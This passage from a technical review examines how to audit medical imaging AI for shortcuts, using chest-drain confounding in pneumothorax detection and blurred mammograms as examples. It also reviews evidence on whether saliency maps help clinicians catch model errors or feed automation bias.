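As with tests of accuracy, the comparison should include a model trained on gaze from the wrong patients. It also has to allow for changes in confidence, because if training makes a model less sure of everything, every fall in its scores will shrink. *RoentMod*, a study that adds synthetic diseases to normal X-rays to see which other diagnoses change, deals with this by converting each score to a percentile of that model's own predictions.

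Swapping a suspected shortcut between images avoids the artificial hole that deleting it would leave. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, swapped the text markers on X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19. If a model uses the markers, moving one from a positive image to a negative one should raise the negative image's score. Because any edit might change the score a little, they compared this change with those from swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. Repeating the swap after gaze training would show whether the markers still influenced the model.

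A patch test won't catch a cue spread across the whole image, such as the view or traces of the hospital where it was taken. For those cues, researchers can change the test set, as Viviano and colleagues did, by removing or reversing the link between the cue and the disease. A model that no longer relies on the shortcut should do about equally well whether the link is removed or reversed. This test requires someone to have thought of the shortcut and recorded it for every patient.

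External validation can reveal shortcuts nobody has thought of, if those shortcuts don't also work at the new hospital. The choice of images matters. In *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2022) tested a method meant to remove shortcuts from COVID-19 models on an outside collection. The positive X-rays came from public figures and other online sources, and the negative ones came from healthy patients at a single American hospital. Li and colleagues acknowledge that using healthy patients may have made the test easier. A model could also have scored well by recognising where each image came from, the kind of shortcut the method was meant to remove. A sound external test needs patients with and without the disease from the same hospital, and ideally is repeated at several hospitals.

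## How a model can look in the right place and reason differently

Suppose a model diagnoses a collapsed lung. Its saliency map matches the radiologist's gaze for that finding, and an occlusion test confirms that the diagnosis depends on that region of the image. We still don't know which feature in the region the model used, what it compared that feature with, or how heavily it weighted the feature against other findings.

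A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray, the edge of the lung then appears as a thin white line with no lung markings beyond it. A radiologist looks for the line, compares the area with the other lung, and considers whether something harmless, such as a skin fold, could look the same. A common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain goes into the same space, so it often appears close to the lung edge on the X-ray. Radiologists look at the drain too, to check its position.

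Let $e$ be 1 if the lung edge is visible and 0 otherwise, and let $d$ be 1 if there is a drain. Here are three made-up models:

$$s_1=4e\qquad\qquad s_2=4d\qquad\qquad s_3=2e+2d$$

For a patient with both a visible lung edge and a chest drain, all three models give a score of 4. If the edge and the drain lie in the same patch, hiding that patch reduces every score to zero, so the three models have identical occlusion maps. For a patient with a collapsed lung but no drain yet, the model that uses only the edge gives 4, the one that uses only the drain gives 0, and the one that uses both gives 2. A fourth model that subtracts one lung's score from the other's would also give the first patient a 4, but it would miss a patient with both lungs collapsed.

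### Chest drains

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) made drains the best-known example of this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They examined a CNN trained on NIH X-rays, which had an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes, noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain, and then labelled the test images for drains. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

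The network therefore did worst on the patients who most needed it. A pneumothorax with a drain is already being treated and usually poses little danger, while an untreated one can kill. The overall score didn't show this because most of the pneumothorax patients in the test set had drains.

The training labels may have encouraged the shortcut. Software extracted them from radiology reports, and *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some images taken after treatment still have the pneumothorax label. If the lung has re-expanded, the drain may be the only thing in the image that predicts the label.

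Later studies found the same pattern in other models. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained CNNs on Stanford's CheXpert collection and tested them on both CheXpert and NIH images. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that had learned from paired images and reports. Five did better on pneumothoraces with drains than on those without, while the sixth detected pneumothorax no better than chance. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, retested one of the six, MedCLIP, after training a small classifier on its features, and found a much smaller gap.

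| Model and test images | AUC with drains | AUC without drains |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, NIH (2019) | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| CNN trained on CheXpert, CheXpert (2022) | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| CNN trained on CheXpert, NIH (2022) | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MedCLIP with a trained classifier, NIH (2026) | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The last row measures something different from the 2022 tests, so its apparent progress may not be real. In the 2022 tests, none of the comparison patients had a drain, so a drain alone could distinguish patients with a pneumothorax from those without. Pedersen and colleagues split both groups by drain status, so that all patients had drains in one test and none did in the other. A model that used only drains would score 0.5 in both tests and show no gap. The score of 0.81 without drains is more encouraging because it suggests that MedCLIP's features contain other evidence of pneumothorax. But the drain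 labels for patients without a pneumothorax came from software, which labelled 46% of them as having a drain. When the team looked at five images labelled as having no drain, three had one.

The most worrying recent result comes from *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight large pretrained models on small pneumothoraces, where the lung edge is hardest to see. With a classifier trained on each model's unchanged features, the best model caught 96.7% of cases with a chest tube, but none of the eight did better than guessing on cases without one. Retraining the whole model helped, but the best result the paper reports for patients without a tube was still only 72%.

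These models did use more than the tube. In the test data, 73.7% of patients with a pneumothorax had a tube, compared with 11.2% of the others. A rule that reported a pneumothorax whenever there was a tube would therefore have an AUC of

$$\frac{1+0.737-0.112}{2}\approx 0.81$$

and the eight models scored between 0.87 and 0.96 across pneumothoraces of all sizes. They had apparently learned some signs of the disease itself, but not enough to find the small, untreated cases.

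The shortcut can also make a model work better for one group of patients than another. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), networks detected pneumothorax better in one sex than the other on the CheXpert dataset. When the researchers balanced the data so that the same share of men and women had chest drains, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

None of these studies compared the models' saliency maps with gaze. The match between a drain detector's map and a radiologist's gaze is inferred from where drains go, and it will fail for some patients because part of the tube lies outside the lung. The performance gaps are also indirect evidence, because patients with drains may have larger pneumothoraces or more reliable labels, either of which would make their images easier to classify. Li and colleagues addressed size by testing only small pneumothoraces, but they still compared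 one group of patients with tubes to a different group without them.

### Blurring the fine detail in mammograms

A more direct approach is to remove one kind of feature from an image and see whether the clinician's or the model's diagnosis changes. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) did this by blurring mammograms, which removes fine detail, such as sharp borders and thin lines, but leaves broad areas of light and dark.

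Ten radiologists read the same 720 examinations, each blurred at random to one of nine levels, including none. No radiologist read an examination twice, since the first reading would have influenced the second. Networks judged every examination at every level. To fill the gaps in the radiologists' readings, the team modelled the chance that a reader calls a breast cancerous as

$$P=\sigma\big(b_g+\mu_n+\gamma_{s,g}+\nu_{r,g}\big)$$

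where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The term $b_g$ is a baseline for lesion type $g$, $\mu_n$ is how suspicious case $n$ looks, and $\nu_{r,g}$ is how readily reader $r$ calls that type of lesion cancer. What remains, $\gamma_{s,g}$, is the effect of blur level $s$ on that type.

For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring had almost no effect on the radiologists, but it made the networks less confident and worse at telling cancers from the rest. The networks were therefore using fine detail that the radiologists didn't need. For microcalcifications (tiny white specks of calcium), blurring affected both, so the experiment couldn't show whether they used different features. If the team had pooled the two types, radiologists and networks would have seemed about equally sensitive to blurring.

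A second experiment suggests that this result reflects networks and radiologists using different parts of the image, rather than different features of the same lesion. Seven radiologists marked the most suspicious regions in 120 of the examinations, and the team blurred only the inside of those regions or only the outside. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the outside harmed the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image, while blurring the inside did much less harm. Most of the fine detail that the networks relied on was therefore outside the regions the radiologists had marked.

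In a 2020 preprint, Makino and colleagues suggested that networks rely on a lesion's border and radiologists on its bright interior. They didn't test this, and they left it out of the published paper's discussion. The evidence on soft tissue is also limited, with only about 30 cancers of that type.

Networks trained on blurred mammograms distinguished soft tissue cancers about as well as networks trained on sharp ones. They evidently did not need the fine detail, so developers may be able to change which features a network uses without specifying where it should look.

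Fine detail can be real evidence of cancer, so it isn't clear that networks should ignore it. In *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, Raat and Evans (2023) did the reverse of blurring: they removed the broad areas of light and dark and kept the detail. Two of the four filters they tested made 34 radiologists better at picking out mammograms of women who would develop cancer two to three years later. Those two weren't next to each other in strength, which is hard to explain and a reason to wait for a replication. A network that uses fine detail outside the marked regions could be using scanner noise or an early sign of cancer, and blurring the images can't show which.

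### Edited pairs of images

The cleanest way to test whether a feature affects a model's output is to compare the outputs for two images of the same patient that differ only in that feature. Hospitals rarely have such pairs, so researchers make them with image generators.

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used an image generator to erase pneumothoraces from X-rays while leaving the drains in place. An ordinary generator tends to erase both, because it was trained on X-rays in which they appear together. RadEdit takes two outlines, one around the area to change and one around the area to protect. The rest of the image can change slightly so that no seam shows. This produced 628 X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax, compared with only 16 in the real test set.

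One network was trained on data in which nearly every patient with a drain had a pneumothorax. It was right on 93.3% of the real test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones, so it still reported a pneumothorax in 82% of the images from which one had been removed. The network might have been responding to traces of the disease that the editor left behind. To check, the team tested a second network, which had also learned to outline pneumothoraces and drains. It was right on 81.7% of the edited images, so leftover disease can't explain most of the first network's errors.

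Researchers can also edit the drain without changing the lung. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) trained three networks on NIH images in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the pneumothorax patients had drains. It then added a drain to each test image without one and removed the drain from the rest. Predictions changed by an average of 0.13, 0.07 and 0.03, respectively. The last network's predictions changed slightly even though drains carried no information in its training data, so this kind of audit needs such a network as a baseline.

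In the first network, adding a drain raised the pneumothorax score by 0.22 on average, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. The editor may not have removed drains completely, or X-rays of patients with drains may contain other clues. Testing in only one direction could therefore badly underestimate how much a network depends on drains.

An auditor can also use edited pairs to measure how much weight a model gives the lung edge, by erasing the edge and the drain separately and comparing how far the score drops each time. To test whether the model compares the two lungs, the auditor can edit the healthy side, leave the collapsed side unchanged, and check whether the score changes.

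All of this depends on the quality of the edits. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) warns that an edit to an X-ray can make the requested change but also alter a second finding or move a device. Its evaluation includes people who judge the images without knowing how each was made. A similar check would make sense before an audit.

### Counterfactual images that physicians interpret

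Researchers can use an image generator to look for features nobody has thought of, as well as to test a suspected one, such as a drain, by removing it. To do this, they train the generator to change an image in whatever way reverses the model's answer, while keeping the rest as close to the original as possible. Physicians then compare the result, called a counterfactual image, with the original and name what changed.

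In 2023, DeGrave and colleagues applied this method to five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Dermatologists examined the generated pairs and found changes in the lesion's pigment pattern, which they use themselves, but also in the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A saliency map centred on the lesion could hardly have shown that colour balance mattered, because colour balance affects the whole photograph.

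The physicians can only name what they can see and recognise. If a generator reversed the model's diagnosis by adding a faint grain to the lung, the physicians might report no difference. The generator may also change features that usually occur together, such as a lesion's colour and border, and then someone has to edit each separately to find out which one affected the diagnosis.

### Tests on a network's internal features

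Concept tests look for a feature inside the network. To test for drains, a researcher records the internal features at one layer, $z$, for X-rays with and without drains and finds the direction, $v$, that best separates the two groups, much as Fel and colleagues did to build their penalty. The test measures how the diagnostic score, $h(z)$, changes when the features move slightly in that direction:

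$$S=\nabla h(z)\cdot v$$

If $S$ is positive for most patients, making the features more drain-like usually raises the pneumothorax score. The researcher repeats the test with directions made from random groups of images, because some of these directions will also change the score by chance.

Kim and colleagues introduced this test in 2018 and tried it on a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The network often rated mild cases as moderate. The test showed that the network's score for mild disease responded to a sign that doctors associate with the moderate stage, and a specialist said she would want to correct this. The sign was a real feature of the disease in the part of the eye where a doctor would look, but the network gave it the wrong weight.

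Finding a direction for a concept shows only that the network's features contain it. Sourget and colleagues could predict patients' sex, age and race from the features of all six models they tested, but they note that this doesn't show the models use these traits to diagnose disease. The measure $S$ also tests how the score responds. It can still mislead, because images with drains may differ from the rest in other ways. If most come from intensive care, the direction may partly represent very sick patients imaged lying down.

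Pedersen and colleagues tried to find out where in the network a shortcut forms by attaching small classifiers to 17 points along MedCLIP's image network. For pneumothorax patients, the classifiers' confidence rose sharply near the end of the network. Earlier research on planted shortcuts had found that compact marks, such as a red square, also emerge in the late layers, so the team took this rise as a sign that the network was using the chest drain. But confidence rose for patients both with and without drains, so the curves are about as consistent with a network that recognises the pneumothorax as with one that recognises the drain.

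Both methods need a person to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite the internal features as a combination of a few simpler ones, does not:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1z+b_1),\qquad \hat z=W_2f+b_2,\qquad L=\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

Here $f$ is a long list of candidate features, and $\hat z$ is an attempt to rebuild $z$ from them. Training keeps the error small, and the last term keeps most candidates at zero for any one image. A person can then look at the images that activate a candidate most strongly and try to name it. Ideally, a network that diagnoses pneumothorax would have one candidate for the lung edge and another for the drain, and switching each off separately would show how much the diagnosis depends on it.

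When MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, changed its answer to a reworded question, researchers traced the change to a single autoencoder feature in its 17th layer. After they fine-tuned the layers around that feature, the model changed its answers less often. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested the fine-tuned model and found that its attention still didn't follow the parts of the X-ray that affected its answers. The feature was useful for making the model consistent, but it concerned the wording of the question and didn't show which signs of disease the model uses.

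### Written inspection steps

A vision-language model can also describe its own reasoning. It might write that the edge of the left lung is visible, that there are no lung markings beyond it, that the right lung looks normal, and that the patient therefore has a pneumothorax. This description seems to answer all the open questions because it includes the feature, the comparison and the conclusion.

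*Seeing Through Experts Eyes* calls the inspection paths of its gaze-trained model, GazeX, "verifiable evidence artifacts", and credits the model with comparing abnormal areas with normal ones as radiologists do. A radiologist can verify that there is a lung edge where the model's output places one, but this only confirms a statement about the patient, not that the model used the lung edge to produce it. A model could respond to the chest drain and then write the description that usually accompanies a pneumothorax in its training reports.

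A reasoning step can influence the model's answer only if the model writes it before the answer, and even then the answer may also depend directly on the image.

Editing both the image and the text can distinguish these routes. For example, an editor could erase the pneumothorax from an X-ray but leave the drain.

| Image | Steps before the answer | Probability of answering "pneumothorax" |
|---|---|---|
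| Original | The model's own | 0.90 |
| Edited | The model writes new ones | 0.20 |
| Edited | Copied from the original image | 0.75 |

The probability falls by 0.70 when the model can write new steps, but by only 0.15 when it has to keep the old ones. Most of the effect therefore passes through the written steps. If the third figure had also been 0.20, the steps would have made no difference to the answer. If the second had been 0.90, neither the steps nor the answer would have depended on the pneumothorax, however well the text read. The method has a weakness, because the old steps contradict the edited image and the model may handle such a conflict unusually.

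Tests that remove the image give reason to doubt that models rely on it. LLaVA-RAD, as described earlier, hardly uses the X-ray. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that the most heavily fine-tuned MedGemma gave the same answer without the image up to 77.9% of the time. They also cite research in which medical VLMs defaulted to typical anatomy when a finding was rare. Matching answers don't prove that a model ignores the image, since it may reach the same answer in different ways with and without it. But they mean that a fluent description of the lung edge is weak evidence that the model needed the lung edge to answer.

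### What a shared location rules out

Advocates of comparing models with gaze can accept all this and still defend the comparison, because a faithful map that matches gaze for the finding makes many bad explanations unlikely, even though it doesn't identify the feature the model uses. For example, a model whose output depends on the lung isn't diagnosing pneumothorax from a token beside the shoulder or a label in the corner. The table compares this check with the edited-pair test for four possible explanations.

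| What the model responds to | Would a faithful map match gaze? | Would erasing the pneumothorax but not the drain lower the score? |
|---|---|---|
| The lung edge | Yes | Yes |
| The drain | Often | No |
| A token beside the shoulder | No | No |
| Traces of the hospital throughout the image | Possibly | No |

A match is more informative when more of the likely shortcuts lie outside the area where radiologists look. If an auditor began by thinking all four possibilities equally likely, and treated "often" and "possibly" as yes, a match would raise the chance that the model uses the lung edge from 25% to 33%. The gain is modest because two of the shortcuts share a location with the disease, so a match doesn't rule them out. With ten possible tokens and labels outside the lungs instead of one, a match would raise the chance from 8% to 33%.

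Some evidence suggests that teaching a model about location helps even when images contain drains. The second network in the study by Pérez-García and colleagues, which had learned to outline pneumothoraces and drains, did far better when the pneumothorax was removed. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that first finds the lungs and then examines the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax. It did about equally well with and without chest tubes. Neither result isolates the effect of location, since the Pérez-García network also had different training data and both systems learned to recognise drains as a separate category. Learning that category may have helped most, because it trains a network to tell the drain apart from the disease.

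An edited pair is the stronger test for the drain and for traces of the hospital, but someone has to choose what to erase and have an editor that can erase it cleanly. A saliency map doesn't require that choice, so it can still lead an auditor to a bright patch over the shoulder that nobody would have thought to edit.

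## Whether saliency maps help clinicians catch a model's errors

A radiologist in the middle of a shift has a minute or two to judge a heatmap and can't rerun the model, while an auditor can spend an afternoon working out why there is a bright patch over the shoulder. The hope is that when the model is wrong, the heatmap will look odd, and the radiologist will notice and overrule the model. Researchers have mostly tested these two steps separately.

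### Plausible maps on wrong answers

To test the first step, Chapagai and colleagues trained a CNN and a vision transformer on X-rays from the NIH, then ran them on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each possible finding on each X-ray counted as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per model. When a model reported a finding, it was wrong between 47% and 66% of the time, depending on the model and the site.

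The maps were poor at marking disease. For 520 findings at Stanford that radiologists had also located, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the finding 57.5% of the time for the CNN and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. Results varied widely between findings. The CNN's map correctly marked an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time at the NIH, but a thickened lung lining only 5.3% of the time in Hanoi.

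A miss also did not mean that the model was wrong. Among the Stanford findings that radiologists had outlined and the models had correctly reported, the brightest point was outside the outline 31% of the time for the CNN and 85% of the time for the transformer. A radiologist who overruled the model whenever this happened would have rejected a correct answer each time.

To see whether a plausible map goes with a correct answer, Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest:

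$$E=\frac{\text{share of the map's brightness inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If the chest covers half the image and contains 80% of the map's brightness, $E$ is 1.6. A map with evenly spread brightness scores 1. The CNN's median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and incorrect reports, and fewer than 3% of its reports scored below 1. About half or more of the CNN's reports were wrong, but a radiologist checking for maps that highlighted the background more than the chest would hardly ever have seen one.

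The next table gives AUCs for how well two scores separated the CNN's correct reports from its false alarms. Confidence is the distance between the model's output and the threshold for reporting a finding.

| Score | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

For the transformer, concentration scored between 0.52 and 0.54 at every site. The team also built an error detector from the model's confidence and whether the model gave the same answer on a mirror image of the X-ray. They fitted the detector at the NIH, with and without the concentration score, and applied it at the other hospitals. Adding concentration changed the CNN detector's AUC by +0.002 at the NIH, −0.009 at Stanford and −0.023 in Hanoi. For both models at all sites, the confidence intervals rule out an AUC gain of more than 0.011.

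The detector did worse in Hanoi because it had learned at the NIH to treat concentrated maps as a sign of error. Among NIH reports made with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, but in Hanoi they were more often right. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to the mix of findings at each hospital, since concentration was almost no help in predicting errors within any single finding at either hospital. A radiologist who learned at one hospital which maps to trust could misjudge the maps at another.

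A confident false alarm also has a bright map, as the way the CNN's maps are calculated would suggest. The misleading evidence, such as a rib crossing a blood vessel, is usually in the chest.

But concentration on the chest is a much cruder test than agreement with gaze. A map that is bright over the healthy left lung scores as well as one that is bright over an opacity in the right. Comparing each map with a radiologist's gaze for the same finding might catch more errors, but the study didn't try this. Its other results are mixed on whether finer location would help. The CNN's maps hit outlined findings more often when the CNN had reported them (68.7%) than overall (54.1%), as one would hope, but the transformer's maps hit them less often when it had reported them (15.1%) than overall (36.8%).

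### Clinicians who saw the wrong place highlighted

The study had no human readers, who might notice things that a single score leaves out. In the best-known test with clinicians, from 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They were shown AI predictions, some of which came from a deliberately biased model, and a random half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

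| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have done nothing or helped by a useful amount, but they didn't make up for all the lost points. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Heatmaps are supposed to help clinicians catch a model's errors in situations very close to this one. Radiologists might have done better, since none of the three professions in the study reads X-rays for a living.

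Specialists don't seem to gain much either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when the prediction came with a saliency map. Of the decisions they changed because of an explanation, 31% were wrong. In another study in the review, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM maps easy to understand and trustworthy. Favorable ratings from clinicians are therefore weak evidence that a display improves their decisions.

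At Emory, Krupinski, Gabriel and colleagues (*Observer performance and eye-tracking variations as a function of AI output format*, 2025) compared four AI displays in the eye-tracking sessions that *GazeRIB* later drew on. The eight readers viewed chest X-rays of patients examined for COVID-19 beside a one-word severity grade, a bar chart of probabilities, a Grad-CAM heatmap, or the heatmap and chart together. After readers saw the AI output, about 1% of their decisions about whether the patient had COVID-19 changed for the better, and fewer than 1% changed for the worse. Readers tended to take longer with more complex displays, such as the heatmap with the chart, and to look back and forth between the X-ray and the AI output more often.

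The design left little room for a larger effect. Most decisions were already correct without AI, and *GazeRIB* reports that each reader had read the same 80 X-rays five times without help before seeing any AI output. Sessions were at least three weeks apart, but some readers had probably made up their minds by the sixth reading. Practice alone could also explain why readers looked at less of the image in the sessions with AI, since those sessions always came later.

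Some results are more favourable. In *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, a 2023 study, five trainee radiologists found the most abnormalities when the software showed both an outline and a heatmap. This suggests that a map can help people find disease when the AI is right, which is different from helping them notice when it is wrong.

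The best evidence for explanations comes from skin cancer. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on features that dermatologists had marked and named. The model highlights a region of a mole and states what is suspicious about it. This is more than a saliency map does, and it is the closest to an expert-matched explanation that anyone has tested on a sizeable group of clinicians. With melanomas and harmless moles weighted equally, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its explanations. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

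Each dermatologist diagnosed only 16 images, so a gain of 2.8 points is less than half an image per dermatologist. They saw the same images first without explanations and then with them, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. Because the explanations combined words with regions, the words may account for most of the gain.

### What readers do when the AI is wrong

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of radiologists reading mammograms with and without AI that marked suspicious regions. With AI, the radiologists were more accurate, spent longer on the lesions and looked at less of the rest of the breast. RSNA (2025) presented this as good news, because AI helped them "devote more of their attention to suspicious areas". That helps when the marks are right, but a cancer the AI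 misses lies in the part of the breast that now gets less attention.

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found a different pattern on chest X-rays. Three radiologists looked for lung nodules on 180 images, once with boxes they believed came from an AI system and once without. When a box correctly marked a nodule, their eyes reached it 1.3 seconds sooner and stayed on it 1.3 seconds longer, but they also covered more of the lungs. The session with boxes always came first, so unfamiliarity with the task may partly explain why they looked longer and more widely.

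The averages don't show that one of the three radiologists followed the boxes nearly always. On 12 healthy X-rays with a misplaced box, this radiologist was right about seven without the box and two with it. On 12 X-rays with a nodule that had no box, the same radiologist was right about eight without AI and two with it. The other two radiologists mostly ignored the misplaced boxes and did slightly better on the unmarked nodules with AI than without it.

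Yet the boxes improved the first reader's overall results. Specificity rose from 63.3% to 81.7%, and sensitivity from 79.2% to 80.8%. The researchers had set the boxes to be right on about 80% of the X-rays with nodules and 80% of those without, and had told the readers so. This radiologist's performance now nearly matched the software's. A study that reported only overall accuracy would have counted the pairing as a success, although the radiologist had almost stopped catching the software's errors.

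Researchers call this over-reliance automation bias, and experience reduces but does not eliminate it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
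|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Other studies have found a similar tendency, to varying degrees. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* mentions research from Milan in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice about a third of the time.

Findings that a model misses may be the hardest errors to catch with a heatmap. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten British breast screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that outlined suspicious regions. Their median sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, but their specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 healthy cases in which the AI raised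 a false alarm.

Readers can inspect and reject a false alarm because the model marks it on the image. A missed cancer usually has no mark, and readers seem to take that as a sign that the scan is normal. Showing a map for every possible finding would give them something to check, but a chest X-ray might then come with a dozen heatmaps, nearly all for diseases the patient doesn't have.

The readers' eye movements changed far less than their decisions. On the missed cancers they made 0.44 fixations a second with AI and 0.47 without. Fixations were also 0.02 seconds shorter on some cases, which were the false alarms according to the researchers' abstract but the missed cancers according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Differences this small can't plausibly explain a 32-point drop in sensitivity. Many readers may have looked at the cancer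 as before and then dismissed it, the kind of decision error Kundel described, but these averages don't show where on the breast they looked.

AI marks may also affect how trainees learn to search. Belde, Kapaj and colleagues, in *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, compared how six trainees and six experts read 50 X-rays before, during and after using AI. The trainees' eye movements became less systematic with AI and stayed that way after it was removed, while the experts' didn't change. A less systematic search isn't necessarily worse, though.

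### How a familiar-looking map could raise trust alone

Clinicians use their own knowledge to interpret a saliency map. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of software that recognises genetic conditions from photographs, gives an example. For a patient with Noonan syndrome, the map was bright around the eyes, and an expert said that it emphasised their downward slant, a classic sign of the condition. The map marked only the eye region, so the network could have been using the distance between the eyes or the shape of the lids instead. The AI was right about this patient, and people who saw the explanation did better and felt more confident. A map highlighting the same region would have supported the same interpretation even if the diagnosis had been wrong.

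*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, calls this an "illusion of interpretability" and warns that it is a particular risk when maps fit clinical intuition. Gaze training is meant to produce such maps.

A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a clinician accepts the AI's answer when the map looks plausible and otherwise ignores the AI and reads the scan alone. Their combined accuracy is

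$$\text{accuracy}=ar+h\,\big[1-ar-(1-a)w\big]$$

where $a$ is the AI's accuracy, $h$ is the clinician's, and $r$ and $w$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that come with a plausible map. In this made-up example, the AI is right about 80 patients in 100 and the clinician alone would be right about 75.

| Maps | Plausible when AI is right | Plausible when AI is wrong | AI errors accepted | Patients diagnosed correctly |
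|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before gaze training | 80% | 40% | 8 of 20 | 85 |
| After, all maps look better | 95% | 95% | 19 of 20 | 80 |
| After, only maps for right answers look better | 95% | 20% | 4 of 20 | 91 |

In the second row, gaze training has made every map more convincing and resulted in five fewer correct diagnoses. The AI's own accuracy would have to rise from 80% to about 86% to offset this loss, a bigger improvement than most gaze-training studies report. In the third row, the training has made the maps a better guide to errors, and patients benefit. Real clinicians don't follow such a simple rule, but the example shows that the important number is how often a wrong answer comes with a convincing map. Developers who report only the average match between maps and gaze omit this number.

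The CNN that Chapagai and colleagues tested resembled the second row even without gaze training, at least by the crude measure of concentration on the chest.

### Showing confidence instead of a place

A clinician deciding whether to trust a model's answer may find an estimate of how reliable it is more useful than a map of which parts of the image influenced it. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* compared several displays for software that identifies anatomy during operations, and surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest average score. One complained that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Others felt that saliency maps tended to highlight the most obvious structures, while maps of the software's certainty were more relevant to the boundaries between tissues, where a surgeon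 can do the most harm.

*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography system that puts each case in one of three zones. In two zones, the AI's positive or negative answer is considered reliable. In the third, the system advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement. In a study presented by Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital, readers' average sensitivity was 61.7% unaided, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the zones. Specificity and AUC didn't differ significantly.

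These figures are striking, but they come from an early study, and Bahl called for larger studies. About a third of the mammograms that unaided readers cleared were cancer cases, so the test set must have contained a far higher share of cancers than ordinary screening does. Because AUC did not clearly improve, it is also unclear whether the readers became better at telling cancers from healthy tissue or just more willing to call women back.

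Even a plain score may help readers reject false alarms. AuntMinnie published a healthy mammogram from the study by Taib and colleagues on which the AI marked three regions, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did with it. This is only one case, but it suggests one reason why the readers coped better with false alarms than with missed cancers.

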